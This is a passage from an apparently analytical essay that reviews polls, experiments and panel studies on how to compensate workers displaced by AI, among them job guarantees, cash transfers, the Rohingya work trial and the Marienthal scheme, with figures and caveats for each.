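Jobs have a smaller lead over a basic income when pollsters ask about each remedy separately. Data for Progress, an American polling group, asked voters in July 2026 about programmes funded by a tax on AI companies. Job creation and training each had 74 per cent support, expanded unemployment insurance 70 and a universal basic income 59. Job creation led basic income by 15 points, compared with 37 in the Blue Rose question that allowed only one answer. An older Gallup poll, which asked only about a basic income for workers displaced by AI, found 48 per cent for it and 52 against. Support also varies with who pays. In Verasight's *A jobs guarantee funded by high-income taxes has broad support* (2026), 65 per cent of American adults backed a federal job guarantee if people earning over $200,000 paid for it, and 75 per cent did if the tax fell on incomes above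 $1 million.

Blue Rose had a political purpose. Its report ends by ranking campaign videos by how much they increase support for Democrats, and *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington, dismisses the whole report as party messaging. The questions should therefore be read closely, but majorities of both Harris voters (57 per cent) and Trump voters (51 per cent) preferred jobs. Bruenig (2026), in *AI could destroy the labor market*, objects that such questions assume AI unemployment needs brand-new policies. Ordinary unemployment insurance was not among the answers.

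In the larger Blue Rose poll, a plurality of the 12,000 respondents thought that every citizen should own an equal share of the robots and AI systems, and even more wanted the profits of AI companies spread widely. Even among Trump voters, more favoured sharing than private ownership. But an equal share in machines that do nearly all the work would pay out something very like a basic income, which the same sample liked less than a job guarantee. The two results may come from different people. If many people gave both answers, they may object to basic income partly because they see it as a handout, and might accept the same money more gladly as owners. The global poll fits that reading, since 46 per cent said the benefits of AI should be shared because AI draws on shared human knowledge, and only 32 per cent saw sharing as compensation for lost jobs.

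The job guarantee is also hard to picture in this scenario. If machines do almost all paid work, somebody would have to invent the guaranteed jobs, and Blue Rose did not say what they would be. Its respondents were probably expressing how they feel about work in general. Fewer than 30 per cent welcomed the chance to pursue their own interests instead of working, even among young people and non-voters, the groups keenest on the idea.

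When asked what they would want for their community if AI automated many jobs, 57 per cent of the global respondents chose free public services such as health care and housing, and 10 per cent chose cash. But when asked how a global AI fund should deliver its resources, 67 per cent chose cash sent straight to people, and 9 per cent chose government grants or better services. The Collective Intelligence Project suspects that people want the services but do not trust governments to run them, which is plausible, as 56 per cent said they distrusted their own government. The same distrust may affect support for a job guarantee, which a government would also have to run.

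### Who is to blame for the layoffs

None of these polls included keeping the old job as an option. Rodrik and Di Tella (2019), in *Labour Market Shocks and the Demand for Trade Protection*, came closer in an experiment with 5,685 Americans in the summer of 2018. They recruited people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks, and paid each of them a dollar. Everyone read a short invented news story about a garment plant in a town called Creekstown. In six versions the plant faced closure, with 900 jobs at risk, and an employee called the consequences devastating. These versions differed in the reason a company spokesman gave for the closure. A control group read about the plant's plans for the year, with no layoffs.

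Each person then chose whether the federal government should do nothing, give workers who lose their jobs financial assistance such as unemployment pay or training, or restrict garment imports, for example with tariffs.

| Reason for the closure | Chose import limits |
|---|---|
| No closure (control group) | 10% |
| Bad management | 12% |
| New technology | 16% |
| Falling demand | 17% |
| Production moves to France | 25% |
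| Production moves to Cambodia | 31% |
| Production moves to Cambodia, with a mention of labour abuses there | 30% |

Financial assistance was the most popular answer, chosen by 68 per cent of the control group, and it kept a majority after every story. Across the six closure stories, the share for doing nothing fell by about half and the share for import limits doubled to one in five. The share for assistance hardly moved overall, but it fell after the stories about foreign production.

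Part of this is arithmetic, because an answer that starts near 70 per cent has less room to grow than one that starts at 10. Rodrik and Di Tella therefore also calculate a persuasion rate:

persuasion rate = (share choosing an answer after the story − share in the control group) / (1 − share in the control group)

The three stories about foreign production raised the share of people favouring import limits from 10 to about 29 per cent, so they won over roughly a fifth of those not already in favour. The other three stories won over 11 per cent of the people who had not already chosen assistance, a smaller but respectable effect.

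Only the story about bad management produced a statistically reliable rise in demand for assistance, and it barely changed demand for import limits. Rodrik and Di Tella suggest that people did not want to reward the managers with a tariff, which protects the employer as well as the staff. The same 900 jobs were at risk in all six stories, so someone who cared only about the workers' losses would have chosen the same remedy each time, and many people did not. Changing only the country, from France to Cambodia, raised demand for protection by about six points.

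The technology story is the one closest to AI, but its result is hard to interpret because a tariff on foreign shirts does not stop a factory from buying machines. Some readers may have wanted to prevent the closure and chosen the only preventive answer on the list. Others may have chosen whichever answer sounded toughest. Nobody could choose to restrict the machines themselves, so the experiment probably understates how many people wanted to. The averages are also a poor guide to any particular town, since Mechanical Turk workers were younger and better educated than Americans in general, and Trump supporters reacted to the trade stories far more strongly than Clinton supporters did (a rise of 33 points, compared with 9).

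For Denise, much would depend on who gets the blame. If her neighbours hear that the insurer's managers bungled the business, this experiment suggests that they will want money for her. If they hear that the company moved her work abroad and used AI to make that possible, more of them will want the move stopped. AI adds another culprit, the company that sells the system. In the March 2026 Blue Rose poll, 55 per cent of Americans said that technology companies should be financially responsible for the jobs AI eliminates, against 24 per cent who would let them earn whatever the market allows. Asked who should fund help for displaced workers, 49 per cent preferred a tax on the companies that profit most from AI and 27 per cent a tax on very large fortunes. These answers combine a remedy with a penalty, and a payment out of general taxation would supply only the first. (Whether real assistance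 reduces the demand for protection is something the record of aid to workers hurt by imports can test.)

### Fear of AI and the wish to slow it down

Later surveys did ask about restricting the machines. *Unpacking Technological Risks*, by Bicchi, Kuo and Gallego, treats demand for what it calls technological protectionism as separate from demand for compensation or retraining. The largest source is a 2024 OECD survey of 27,000 people in 27 of the organisation's mostly rich member countries. IFOW's *AI, the Future of Work, and the Politics of the Welfare State* summarises an analysis of the answers that compares the people who thought AI was likely to take their job within five years, about 35 per cent, with the rest.

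A robot tax, a levy on companies that automate, divided the two groups most. About 60 per cent of people who feared for their jobs supported it, compared with 47 per cent of those who felt safe. A basic income had the support of 55 per cent of the first group and roughly 50 per cent of the second, and nearly half of each group supported unemployment benefits. Retraining was more popular among people who felt safe, with more than 60 per cent in favour, compared with 53 per cent of those who feared for their jobs.

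So retraining, the remedy that governments offer most readily, appeals less to the people it is for. Someone about to lose a job needs money at once, while a course pays off later, if at all, and AI might take the next occupation too. *Dealing with Technological Change*, an earlier study of 24 OECD countries, made the point about immediate need and predicted that people at risk would choose unemployment benefits over retraining when they could not have both. The newer data also show less support for retraining among fearful people, but little extra support for benefits. All of these findings are correlations, and fearful people differ from confident ones in ways that no survey fully measures.

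People support retraining more when it is for others. Churchill, Vromen and Ruppanner (2025), in *Policy interventions for the future of work*, surveyed 1,035 Australians in May 2022, before ChatGPT. They asked whether technology would replace "some jobs", but not about the respondent's own. Those who expected more replacement supported training, a basic income and a tax on technology companies more strongly. Retraining for older workers had 78 per cent support, a basic income for workers facing job loss 70 per cent and the tax 43 per cent. The last two figures need caution, because the paper gives both policies the same average score, which is hard to reconcile with a gap of 27 points.

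Politics also affects the answers. *They're Coming for You!* (Haglin, Jordan and Ferguson, 2023) found that people in the United States who expected to lose their job to automation were more likely to support a basic income, but that the link varied considerably by party. In the OECD data, people who thought that many benefit claimants were undeserving tended to prefer robot taxes and retraining to benefits and basic income. A robot tax suits such people because it costs taxpayers nothing and keeps others at work. Its popularity does not show whether they want automation slowed down or only want companies to pay, since a tax does both.

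### When an offer of money lowers acceptance

People may support a remedy without accepting the change that makes it necessary. A well-known Swiss study gives reason to doubt that a generous offer from an employer or a government would win their consent. In the 1990s, when Switzerland was looking for somewhere to store its nuclear waste, the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked residents whether they would accept a repository in their area, first without compensation and then with it. Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013) reports that acceptance among 305 residents fell from 50.8 to 24.6 per cent when the question included money, and that in a second survey of 206 it fell from 41.0 to 27.4 per cent. The size of the offer made no difference.

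In standard economics, paying people to accept something unwelcome should make them more willing to accept it. Frey, Oberholzer-Gee and Eichenberger (1996), in *The old lady visits your backyard*, explain why support for a waste repository fell when residents were offered money. They say that people rejected what looked like a bribe, and that the money crowded out public spirit. A resident might agree to the repository because the waste has to go somewhere and her country has asked, but once she is offered money she may see it as a sale and refuse because the price is too low or the deal seems shabby. Other explanations are possible, such as a large payment making the repository sound more dangerous.

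Little of this applies to ordinary severance pay. Denise has no civic duty to give up her job to software, so the money cannot crowd out any public spirit. The insurer did not ask for her consent, and the payment replaces wages she needs. The unemployed Austrians became much keener on the guaranteed job as the pay rose, as people usually do when offered more money.

A closer parallel is a payment in return for agreement. If the insurer had asked Denise's department to spend six months correcting the new system's mistakes and then leave, some staff might have helped out of loyalty, or because faster claims help families with burnt kitchens. A bonus could have made them feel that they were selling their colleagues' jobs. Workers voting on an automation plan might react the same way to a cash offer. No study here tests that, and workers regularly bargain over money without taking offence, so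 the Swiss result is a reason for employers to be careful how they make the offer, but only a weak reason not to make one.

Evidence from other siting disputes is mixed. *Does financial compensation increase the acceptance of power lines?* (2017), a large randomised experiment in Germany, found that payments to individuals lowered acceptance and payments to the community had no effect. But in a randomised choice experiment on nuclear waste, Bonev, Emmenegger and colleagues found that economic incentives made people less inclined to enjoy nuclear power while refusing the waste. According to the 1996 paper, a series of offers may eventually win over a host community. And in a Swiss survey reported in gfs.bern's *Proposed deep repository for radioactive waste currently enjoys majority acceptance*, 71 per cent agreed that the region that takes the waste should receive a reward, as long as it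 is not excessive. Most of those respondents would not be living next to the waste.

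## Trials that gave some people work and others cash

A researcher can find out what a job is worth apart from its pay by giving two similar groups the same money and only one of them a job. Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022), in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, did this with 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh. Their trial separates work from pay more cleanly than a survey can, but the refugees' circumstances were very different from those of workers in an American insurance office.

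### Equal money in a refugee camp

About 780,000 Rohingya, an ethnic group from western Myanmar, fled into Bangladesh in late 2017 to escape ethnic cleansing. Bangladesh bars them from formal jobs, and military checkpoints make informal work outside the camps risky. The trial's participants were aged 18 to 45, and only 11 per cent had worked in the previous month. They spent about eight waking hours a day on what the researchers counted as leisure, such as napping or sitting idle, and 78 per cent screened as depressed on a standard questionnaire.

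The researchers randomly assigned 149 blocks of the camps, with five participants in each, to one of three arms for eight weeks:

- In the control arm, 165 people received 50 taka a week (about $0.60) for answering a five-minute survey.
- In the cash arm, another 165 people received 450 taka a week ($5.30) for answering the same survey.
- In the work arm, 415 people received 150 taka for each day's work and worked three days a week on average, which also came to 450 taka.

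The researchers estimated that this was enough money to double what a refugee in the camps could consume in a week. The median participant had no savings.

The workers walked round their block four times a day and recorded what fifteen of their neighbours were doing. They made tally marks under pictures of activities such as napping, praying and queuing for rations, so nobody needed to read. The work took about two and a half hours a day. The researchers explained that aid organisations needed the information to plan their services, and they checked the sheets every week for mistakes and copying. At least 98 per cent of the workers completed the job each week.

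At the end, the researchers combined seven measures of well-being into one index. The table gives the gain over the control arm in standard deviations, and a minus sign means people did worse.

| Measure | Work | Cash | Is the gap between work and cash statistically reliable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined index | 0.21 | 0.06 | Yes |
| Less depression | 0.24 | 0.01 | Yes |
| Less stress | 0.24 | 0.06 | Yes |
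| Life satisfaction | 0.29 | 0.23 | No |
| Social contact | 0.17 | 0.08 | No |
| Self-worth | 0.14 | −0.09 | Yes |
| Sense of control | 0.23 | 0.04 | Yes |
| Sense of stability | 0.25 | 0.07 | Yes |

Work raised the combined index nearly four times as much as cash did, and the effect of cash was too small to distinguish from zero. The gains from work are modest by the usual standard, but a year of weekly counselling for refugee mothers in the same camps reduced depression by only 0.15. At the end of the trial, 84 per cent of the control arm still screened as depressed, and the share in the work arm was ten points lower. The share with moderate or severe depression was five points lower in the work arm, a difference that could be due to chance.

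Cash did nearly as well as work on life satisfaction, so a researcher who had measured only that would have concluded that the money was what mattered. The workers also did better than the cash group on tests of memory and arithmetic, where people can't easily fake a better score to please an interviewer.

Most of the advantage of work over cash came from the men. Among men, work raised the combined index by 0.23 and cash by 0.05. Among women the figures were 0.17 and 0.09, a gap small enough to be chance. Work reduced men's depression by 0.28 and cash did not reduce it, while women's depression fell slightly with either (by 0.12 and 0.09). When asked to rank themselves against the most valued member of their family, men with work ranked themselves higher than the control arm did and men with cash ranked themselves lower, but women ranked themselves slightly higher with either. Hussam and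 colleagues suggest that a man who expects to provide for his family may find a handout humiliating. That is plausible, but the trial had only about 220 women, all of whom had their husbands' permission to take part, and the differences between the sexes are not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

The researchers learned less about which part of the job helped. Well-being fell by about a tenth of a standard deviation for each day since a person had last worked, so doing the work mattered, not just having the title. The researchers also gave a random half of the workers a calendar of working days to add structure, but it made no difference. The workers had only about half a conversation a day more than the cash arm, and they reported spending their time in much the same way. Under Jahoda's theory, structure and company should have helped more. But the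 camp is a poor place to test the value of company because the average refugee already talked to fourteen adults a day, whereas Denise would lose most of her daily conversations along with her job.

### Working for nothing

When the eight weeks were over, the researchers surprised the work arm with an offer of one more week. They said they were short of funds and could not pay everyone the old wage, and asked each person whether they would work at each of a series of wages, going down to zero. A random draw then set the wage, and only people who had said yes to that wage got the week's work, at that rate. People did best to answer truthfully, because they could not raise their pay by holding out and risked losing work they wanted if they tried.

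Ninety-seven per cent of the workers wanted the extra week of work, and 70 per cent were willing to do it for nothing. The researchers then offered these volunteers 200 taka to give up the work and answer a short survey at the end of the week. That sum was more than a day's wages and about what the average refugee had in savings. Most still preferred to work unpaid, and they made up 55 per cent of all the workers. In their abstract, Hussam and colleagues put the share willing to forgo cash and work for free at 66 per cent.

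This is stronger evidence than a poll answer because the refugees stood to lose a sum that mattered to them, whereas a person loses nothing by telling a pollster that work means more than money. Of those who wanted the week's work, 99 per cent completed it at the wage they drew. The refugees had also done the job for two months, so they knew what they were choosing.

The result covers only one week of about seven and a half hours. Nobody had to choose between unpaid work and the full 450 taka, so it shows at most that a majority valued the week of work at something over 200 taka, a little under half the usual wage. Some people may have hoped that staying on good terms with the organisation would lead to more work. But the researchers had told them repeatedly that it would not, and the certificates of participation they gave to a random half of participants did not improve well-being.

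Most workers in the Jacobs survey would have left their jobs for less than their salary, but a majority of the refugees would in effect have paid to work. I would put this down to circumstances rather than character. A refugee who cannot legally take a job and already has eight idle hours a day gets very little from not working. A person who stops working in a rich country may have a garden, a car and enough savings to visit relatives.

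The trial therefore probably overstates what work would add for someone like Denise, and better reflects conditions in a town where AI has removed most jobs and nothing has replaced them.

The trial also lasted only eight weeks. Cash for that long can buy better food but can't fund retraining or a new business, so the trial is weak evidence of what a secure income would do over several years. The job was light and part-time, with a considerate employer. Six weeks after it ended, the former workers still reported better well-being and less stress than the control group.

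### The job guarantee in Marienthal

In October 2020 the public employment service of Lower Austria began offering a job to every resident of Gramatneusiedl, the municipality that includes Marienthal, who had been out of work for nine months or more. The scheme ran until March 2024 on a budget of €7.4 million. Kasy and Lehner, who designed the trial with the service, explain that people had to attend an information event and up to eight weeks of training, as Austrian benefit rules normally require, but could then refuse the job and keep their benefits. Nobody who received an offer refused it.

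Of the 112 people who became eligible, 80 found a job. Kasy and Lehner mention illness and a prison sentence among the reasons some people never got an offer. A new social enterprise employed 45 of the 80, another 22 took subsidised jobs with ordinary employers, and 13 found jobs without a subsidy. The enterprise's staff looked after children, restored furniture, kept public gardens, helped elderly residents and refurbished the local museum. They could propose their own projects, and people with health problems or family duties got lighter or shorter work. The pay was the minimum that unions and employers had agreed for the occupation, around €1,500 a month, compared with an average wage of €3,308 in the municipality.

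Kasy and Lehner sorted the 62 people eligible at the start into 31 pairs matched on age, sex, education, health, benefit level, past unemployment and other traits. A random draw decided which member of each pair would start work in December 2020 and which in April 2021. They surveyed both groups in February 2021 to compare people who had started work with their matches who were still waiting. They also surveyed long-term unemployed people in three similar towns that had no job guarantee. All outcomes in the table except income are scored from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

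| Outcome, February 2021 | First group, in the scheme's jobs | Second group, still waiting | Similar people in other towns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | €1,280 | €890 | €890 |
| Benefits of work (Jahoda's five, plus freedom from financial strain) | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Well-being | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Social inclusion | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Social status | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Physical health | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
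| Freedom from depression symptoms | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.61 |

The first group clearly gained in income, well-being and the benefits of work. The gain in social inclusion was large but uncertain, and the differences in physical health and depression could be due to chance. Most questions had answers from only about twenty people in each group, so the trial could detect little besides large effects. This limits the evidence that the jobs restored what Jahoda thought work provides. Kasy and Lehner list time structure and collective purpose among the large gains, but measured separately, these rose by only 0.05 and 0.06, too little to rule out chance. The evidence was stronger for improvements in recognition from others (0.14) and financial strain (0.20).

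The people still waiting to start work had no more money than the unemployed in other towns, yet they reported higher social status and said their well-being had improved more. Their status was already as high as that of the people in work. They had just begun their training, so some of this may come from the attention they received, but a start date also gives people a respectable answer when asked what they do. That fits the earlier finding that retired people, who have an accepted reason for not working, lose little status. If the effect is real, a firm promise of a job soon after a layoff would help people even before the job begins.

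The trial cannot separate the effect of work from the effect of pay, because the people who started work also received about €390 a month more. The extra money may not explain all of the benefits, though. By February 2022 the income gap between Gramatneusiedl and the other towns had shrunk to about €140 a month, but the gap in the benefits of work was as wide as before (0.13, compared with 0.12). This evidence is weak because the comparison is not randomised and fewer than a third of the people approached in the other towns answered.

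Guaranteed jobs might also take work away from other people. To check this, Kasy and Lehner compared Gramatneusiedl with a synthetic town, a weighted average of seven real municipalities whose combined unemployment had closely tracked Gramatneusiedl's for ten years. Relative to the synthetic town, long-term unemployment in Gramatneusiedl fell by about 1.5 percentage points, to under 1 per cent of the working-age population, a bigger fall than in any of the 25 towns they used as a check. Total unemployment fell by about a point, which is within the ordinary variation between towns. Short-term unemployment did not clearly rise. It would have risen by half if every guaranteed job had destroyed an ordinary one, so the scheme did not simply move unemployment around, though a smaller loss of ordinary jobs could have gone undetected.

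Over three and a half years, eligible people in Gramatneusiedl spent an average of 771 days in work, compared with 216 in the other towns. Nearly all of the extra days were in subsidised jobs. Days in ordinary employment rose only from 169 to 198, so the scheme gave most people work but did not lead them back to the ordinary job market. By contrast, *Reintegrating Older Long-Term Unemployed Workers* (Ahammer, Halla and colleagues, 2026) found that the gains from a separate Austrian scheme, a temporary job guarantee for older people, came from participants moving to new firms and industries. It found no measurable short-run effect on health.

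Estimates of cost differ between versions of the Marienthal study. In the version accepted for publication in February 2026, Kasy and Lehner put the cost at €237 per participant per month and the rise in participants' income at €102. An earlier version, covering the period up to December 2022, put both at just under €400. On the newer figures, the state could have raised these people's incomes more than twice as much by giving them the money instead. The case for the jobs then depends on the recognition and well-being that came with them, and on how much the town values its gardens and childcare.

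### Steady cash in rich countries

The main cash trials in rich countries compared people who received a regular payment with people who did not, and offered nobody a job. The most encouraging results come from a German randomised trial that paid people €1,200 a month for three years with no conditions. *Welfare for the 21st century* (Economics for Inclusive Prosperity, 2026), Kasy and Lehner's review of work and cash schemes, summarises the results, which Kasy helped to produce. The payments had essentially no effect on whether people worked. Some moved to part-time hours, and the state lost about €90 a month per person in taxes and contributions, or 7.5 per cent of the payment.

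Recipients' mental health, life satisfaction and sense of purpose improved considerably, and much of the gain outlasted the payments. Kasy and his co-authors attribute this to autonomy, the feeling of being in charge of one's own life. Recipients also saved more, gave more away, slept more and spent more time with friends.

The gain in purpose seems to conflict with another claim in the same review, that cash does not by itself promote meaning. The two are easier to reconcile because the recipients mostly kept their jobs. They already had the structure and company of work, and the money let them arrange the rest of their lives better. Denise, however, would receive her payment in place of a job. The German trial is good evidence that a guaranteed income improves the lives of people in work, but much weaker evidence that it would make up for losing work.

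American results are less encouraging. OpenResearch, a nonprofit research group, paid people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years. Their mental health improved in the first year, but the gain had disappeared by the second, and they worked slightly less than the comparison group. Economics for Inclusive Prosperity counts this among several North American trials with weak or no effects on mental health, and suggests that larger and more predictable payments work better because they let people make real changes. That may explain the results of the smaller schemes, but it is less convincing for OpenResearch, whose payments were nearly as large as the German ones and lasted as long. The recipients' circumstances probably matter as well, since $1,000 a month does less for a family with debts and no health insurance than €1,200 does for a German with a steady job.

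The Finnish trial is closer to the situation of displaced workers, because it gave money to unemployed people, who could keep it if they found work. It paid €560 a month throughout 2017 and 2018, roughly what they would have received in basic unemployment benefit. The payment had only a modest effect on employment. Recipients reported higher life satisfaction than the comparison group, but most people in both groups did not answer the survey. Since the amount hardly differed from the benefit, any gain must have come mainly from the absence of conditions.

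### Chosen work and assigned work

The refugees and the Austrians could both refuse the work, so the trials cannot measure the effect of compulsion. They do weaken one argument for it, that unemployed people need a push because they do not know they would benefit from work. Most of the refugees were willing to give up money to work. In Gramatneusiedl everyone with an offer accepted, although refusing would have cost them nothing. When Lehner described a similar job at a similar wage to unemployed Austrians, 69 per cent said they would take it, close to the 71 per cent of eligible people in Gramatneusiedl who ended up in work.

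Economics for Inclusive Prosperity gives the standard economic objection to work requirements. People who expect to gain from a job will take it if offered, so a requirement changes the behaviour only of those who would rather not take it, and makes them worse off by their own judgement. This objection depends on people judging correctly. The refugees had done their work for eight weeks when they put a price on it, but someone who has spent a year at home may underrate a job she has never tried. The Austrian scheme dealt with this sensibly by making people come and look, then letting them decide.

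There is less evidence that the work has to be useful. The planners in Gramatneusiedl took care to create meaningful jobs, but nobody compared them with pointless ones. In the camp, the researchers told workers that their tallies would help the community, yet the workers' sense of their value to the community hardly rose after accounting for their standing in the family. Pay may also have been part of the benefit. The refugees' well-being improved during eight weeks of paid work, and their willingness to do one unpaid week does not show that the improvement would have lasted through a year of unpaid work.

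For displaced office workers, the main obstacle is likely to be the quality of the job. The people in these trials had been idle for a long time, so the work compared well with that. Denise would compare it with her old job and might see it as a step down. But the Gramatneusiedl scheme let people propose their own projects, so she could have proposed an office to help residents with insurance claims, including those an AI system had turned down.

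## What people and towns missed when their industries closed

The refugees in Bangladesh and the unemployed Austrians had been without work for a long time before anyone measured what a job did for them. To see what people lose when they stop working, researchers need interviews from when they still had jobs. Researchers for the German Socio-Economic Panel have interviewed the same households every year since 1984, and they ask people how satisfied they are with their life as a whole, from 0 (completely dissatisfied) to 10 (completely satisfied).

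### How much of the loss is money

Winkelmann and Winkelmann (1998), in *Why Are the Unemployed So Unhappy?*, analysed the life satisfaction scores of West German men aged 20 to 64 between 1984 and 1989. Men who had a job at one interview and were unemployed at the next dropped by an average of 1.19 points, and men who found work again gained 1.12. Those who were still unemployed a year later had not recovered. The drop is large, given that in 1984 employed men averaged 7.6 and unemployed men 5.6. Less satisfied men were slightly more likely to lose their jobs, since those who later became unemployed averaged 7.3 in 1984, but the study accounts for this by comparing each man with himself over time.

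Men's scores fell by 1.40 points if they had lost their job through bankruptcy, staff cuts or trouble with a supervisor, and by 0.89 if they had left by choice, though the difference could be due to chance. The drop among men who left by choice is hard to reconcile with the Jacobs survey, in which about three-quarters of workers said they would leave for their full salary or less. The German men had no guaranteed income after leaving, and some had probably expected to find another job by the time of the interview. Still, the drop in their scores is a reason to suspect that workers underestimate what they would miss.

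To separate money from the rest, Winkelmann and Winkelmann estimated what unemployment does to a man whose household income stays the same. Their model predicts whether a man is more satisfied than average, and it measures every influence in the same units. Unemployment at an unchanged income costs 0.96 units, and doubling the household's income adds roughly 0.13. German men typically lost 40 to 50 per cent of their income when they lost their job. For a man whose household income halves, the two losses are:

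Loss from having less money = 0.13 × 0.5 = 0.065

Loss from everything else = 0.96

On these figures money accounts for about 6 per cent of the total. Winkelmann and Winkelmann, in *Unemployment*, an earlier version of the paper, put its share at 7 to 15 per cent. If shares like these hold for the 1.19-point drop, lost income explains between 0.1 and 0.2 points and everything else explains about one whole point. (The conversion is rough, because the model's units are not points on the scale.)

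By the same arithmetic, a man's income would have to rise by about 700 per cent to make up for being unemployed. But the model uses the logarithm of income, and solving it exactly gives an income more than a thousand times the original. The model therefore can't be used to work out what sum would compensate anyone, and the 700 per cent figure is a poor basis for setting benefits.

The share of the loss attributed to money is also almost certainly too low. Winkelmann and Winkelmann measured household income only at the time of the interview. A man who loses a good job may earn less for the next twenty years, and their calculation counts his worry about that as a non-monetary loss. People also report their household income inaccurately, which makes income look less important than it is. Paul and colleagues looked at people's financial situation more broadly and found a larger role for money.

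### Retiring from unemployment

Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2011), in *Changing Identity*, used the same German panel, from 1984 to 2009, to follow people over 50 into retirement. Some had been working until then, and 696 had been unemployed for at least two years. Studying the second group let them hold both money and daily life nearly constant, since these people had no job before or after retiring.

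| | Last interview before retiring | First interview after retiring |
|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction, long-term unemployed | 6.12 | 6.47 |
| Life satisfaction, employed | 7.17 | 7.16 |
| Monthly income, long-term unemployed | €1,208 | €1,283 |
| Monthly income, employed | €1,944 | €1,880 |

The unemployed gained 0.35 points in satisfaction although their income, adjusted for household size, rose by only 6 per cent. The employed gave up their routine and their colleagues but were as satisfied as before.

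Hetschko and colleagues explain this with an idea from the economists George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton, who argue that people's well-being depends partly on living up to what others expect of someone in their position. People expect an able-bodied adult of working age to have a job, and an unemployed man of 60 doesn't meet that expectation. Once he draws a pension, he is still not working, but nobody expects him to, and he stops expecting it of himself.

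Hetschko and colleagues go further and conclude that missing routine and company do not seem to matter much in the long run, since life satisfaction recovered without either. That conclusion is too strong, because a question about life as a whole invites people to compare their life with what they think it should be, so a change in expectations would show up most in the answer. They cite earlier work in which long-term unemployed people felt about as good during the day as people with jobs, but were much less satisfied with their lives. The lack of company that Paul and colleagues found among retired people may also not show up in answers to such a question.

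Financial security is a rival explanation for the gain. Unemployment benefit in Germany could depend on a means test and on satisfying the benefit office, while a pension lasts for life, so the income of the newly retired became far more certain even though it hardly rose. Hetschko and colleagues found that the gain remained after they allowed for the stress of looking for work, but they did not measure how secure people felt about their money. If security explains much of the gain, a truly guaranteed income would bring some of the same relief without any change of role.

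The averages also fit the theory less well than they first appear to. Hetschko and colleagues had data on the last year in work for 258 people. Their satisfaction averaged 6.31 in that year, 6.25 during unemployment and 6.61 after retirement, so losing the job barely lowered it and retiring raised it above the starting point. But that last working year may already have been a bad one. With income, health and family circumstances held constant, men were about 0.3 points less satisfied during the spell of unemployment before retirement than across all their working years after 50, and 0.6 points less satisfied during other spells. For women, the differences were 0.25 and 0.16, and the second could be due to chance.

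The gain on retiring also varied with sex and work history. Unemployed men gained about 0.3 points whether or not they had been unemployed before. Women who had been unemployed before gained 0.36, but women with an otherwise unbroken work record gained 0.05, give or take about 0.4. Denise, with twenty-two years at one company, is in the last group, so the study gives little reason to expect that calling her retired would cheer her up.

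For people like the men in the study, the result suggests that a government or employer might restore some of their standing by giving them a recognised role, even without finding them work. Early retirement is the obvious example, and Spain's agreement to close its coal mines offered it to older miners. In a later summary of their checks, Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb report that the gain from retiring was, if anything, larger when people had not chosen when to retire. In Gramatneusiedl, people still waiting for a guaranteed job already reported as much status as those who had started, which hints at the same effect.

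Age limits how far this can go. In the earlier German study, men over 50 who were outside the labour force were no less satisfied than men in work, but men aged 30 to 49 who were outside it were clearly less satisfied. People already know what a pensioner is, whereas if a ministry invented a title for a displaced claims handler of 38, her neighbours would still have to accept it.

### Places recovered, workers mostly did not

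Satisfaction surveys follow individuals wherever they live, but closures often hit whole towns. The best-studied case is the China trade shock, the surge in Chinese exports in the 1990s and 2000s that closed many American factories. *Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) linked workers' earnings records to census data and tracked both the workers and their areas from 2000 to 2019. It compared commuting zones, areas where most people both live and work, that faced more competition from Chinese imports with those that faced less.

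After 2010 the exposed areas regained more jobs than they had lost, though it took over a decade and factory work did not return. The new jobs were in schools, medical services, shops, hotels and restaurants, and many of them paid poorly. They went disproportionately to women, graduates, Hispanic Americans and immigrants, and many of the new workers had been children when the factories closed. Jobs outside manufacturing grew by about ten times the number of former factory workers who moved into them.

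The table covers people who worked in manufacturing in 2000. It shows how much more or less common each outcome was by 2019 for each standard deviation of exposure, roughly the gap between an average area and a clearly hard-hit one.

| Situation in 2019 | Difference in hard-hit areas (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Still in manufacturing in the same area | −1.19 |
| In another line of work in the same area | +2.49 |
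| Working in a different area | −1.63 |

These add up to about a third of a percentage point fewer people in work, so by 2019 the employment rate of the former factory workers had nearly caught up. But workers who had started in the bottom or middle third of earnings were less likely to reach the top third, and many people from well-paying industries had moved to poorly paying ones. Workers in the top third mostly regained jobs at their old level. The effects look small because they are averages across everyone in manufacturing, most of whom never lost a job to Chinese imports.

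Economists had expected displaced workers to move to where the jobs were, but those in hard-hit areas became less likely to leave. Autor and colleagues suggest that older workers stayed, and that their pensions and public health insurance then paid for much of the new work in local clinics. Cheaper housing may also have kept people there.

Official figures for a town that lost its industry could show a success while the people who bore the loss remained worse off. A subsidy that brings in a hospital and a distribution centre is good for the town, but it is redress for a laid-off 52-year-old machinist only if he gets one of the new jobs and wants it.

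The largest group of people who lost out had never held the jobs. Autor and colleagues found that manufacturing shrank mainly because fewer young men without degrees entered it, rather than because existing workers left. A young man who would have followed his father into the plant gets no severance, no farewell lunch and no place in a retraining scheme for laid-off workers. The same point applies to AI, since some economists have found its early effects concentrated among entry-level workers. If Denise's company stops hiring trainees three years before it closes her department, the people it would have hired also lose something, and almost every form of redress discussed so far would miss them.

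### Deaths after layoffs

Losing a job can shorten a person's life. In *Job Displacement and Mortality*, Sullivan and von Wachter (2009) matched Pennsylvania earnings records from the 1970s and 1980s with death records up to 2006. They studied men who had worked for the same employer for several years and left between 1980 and 1986 while the employer was cutting at least 30 per cent of its staff. In the year after the layoff, these men were 50 to 100 per cent more likely to die than similar men who kept their jobs. Twenty years later, their yearly risk was still 10 to 15 per cent higher. For a man laid off at 40, this would mean losing 12 to 18 months of life. Men laid off close to retirement age were little affected.

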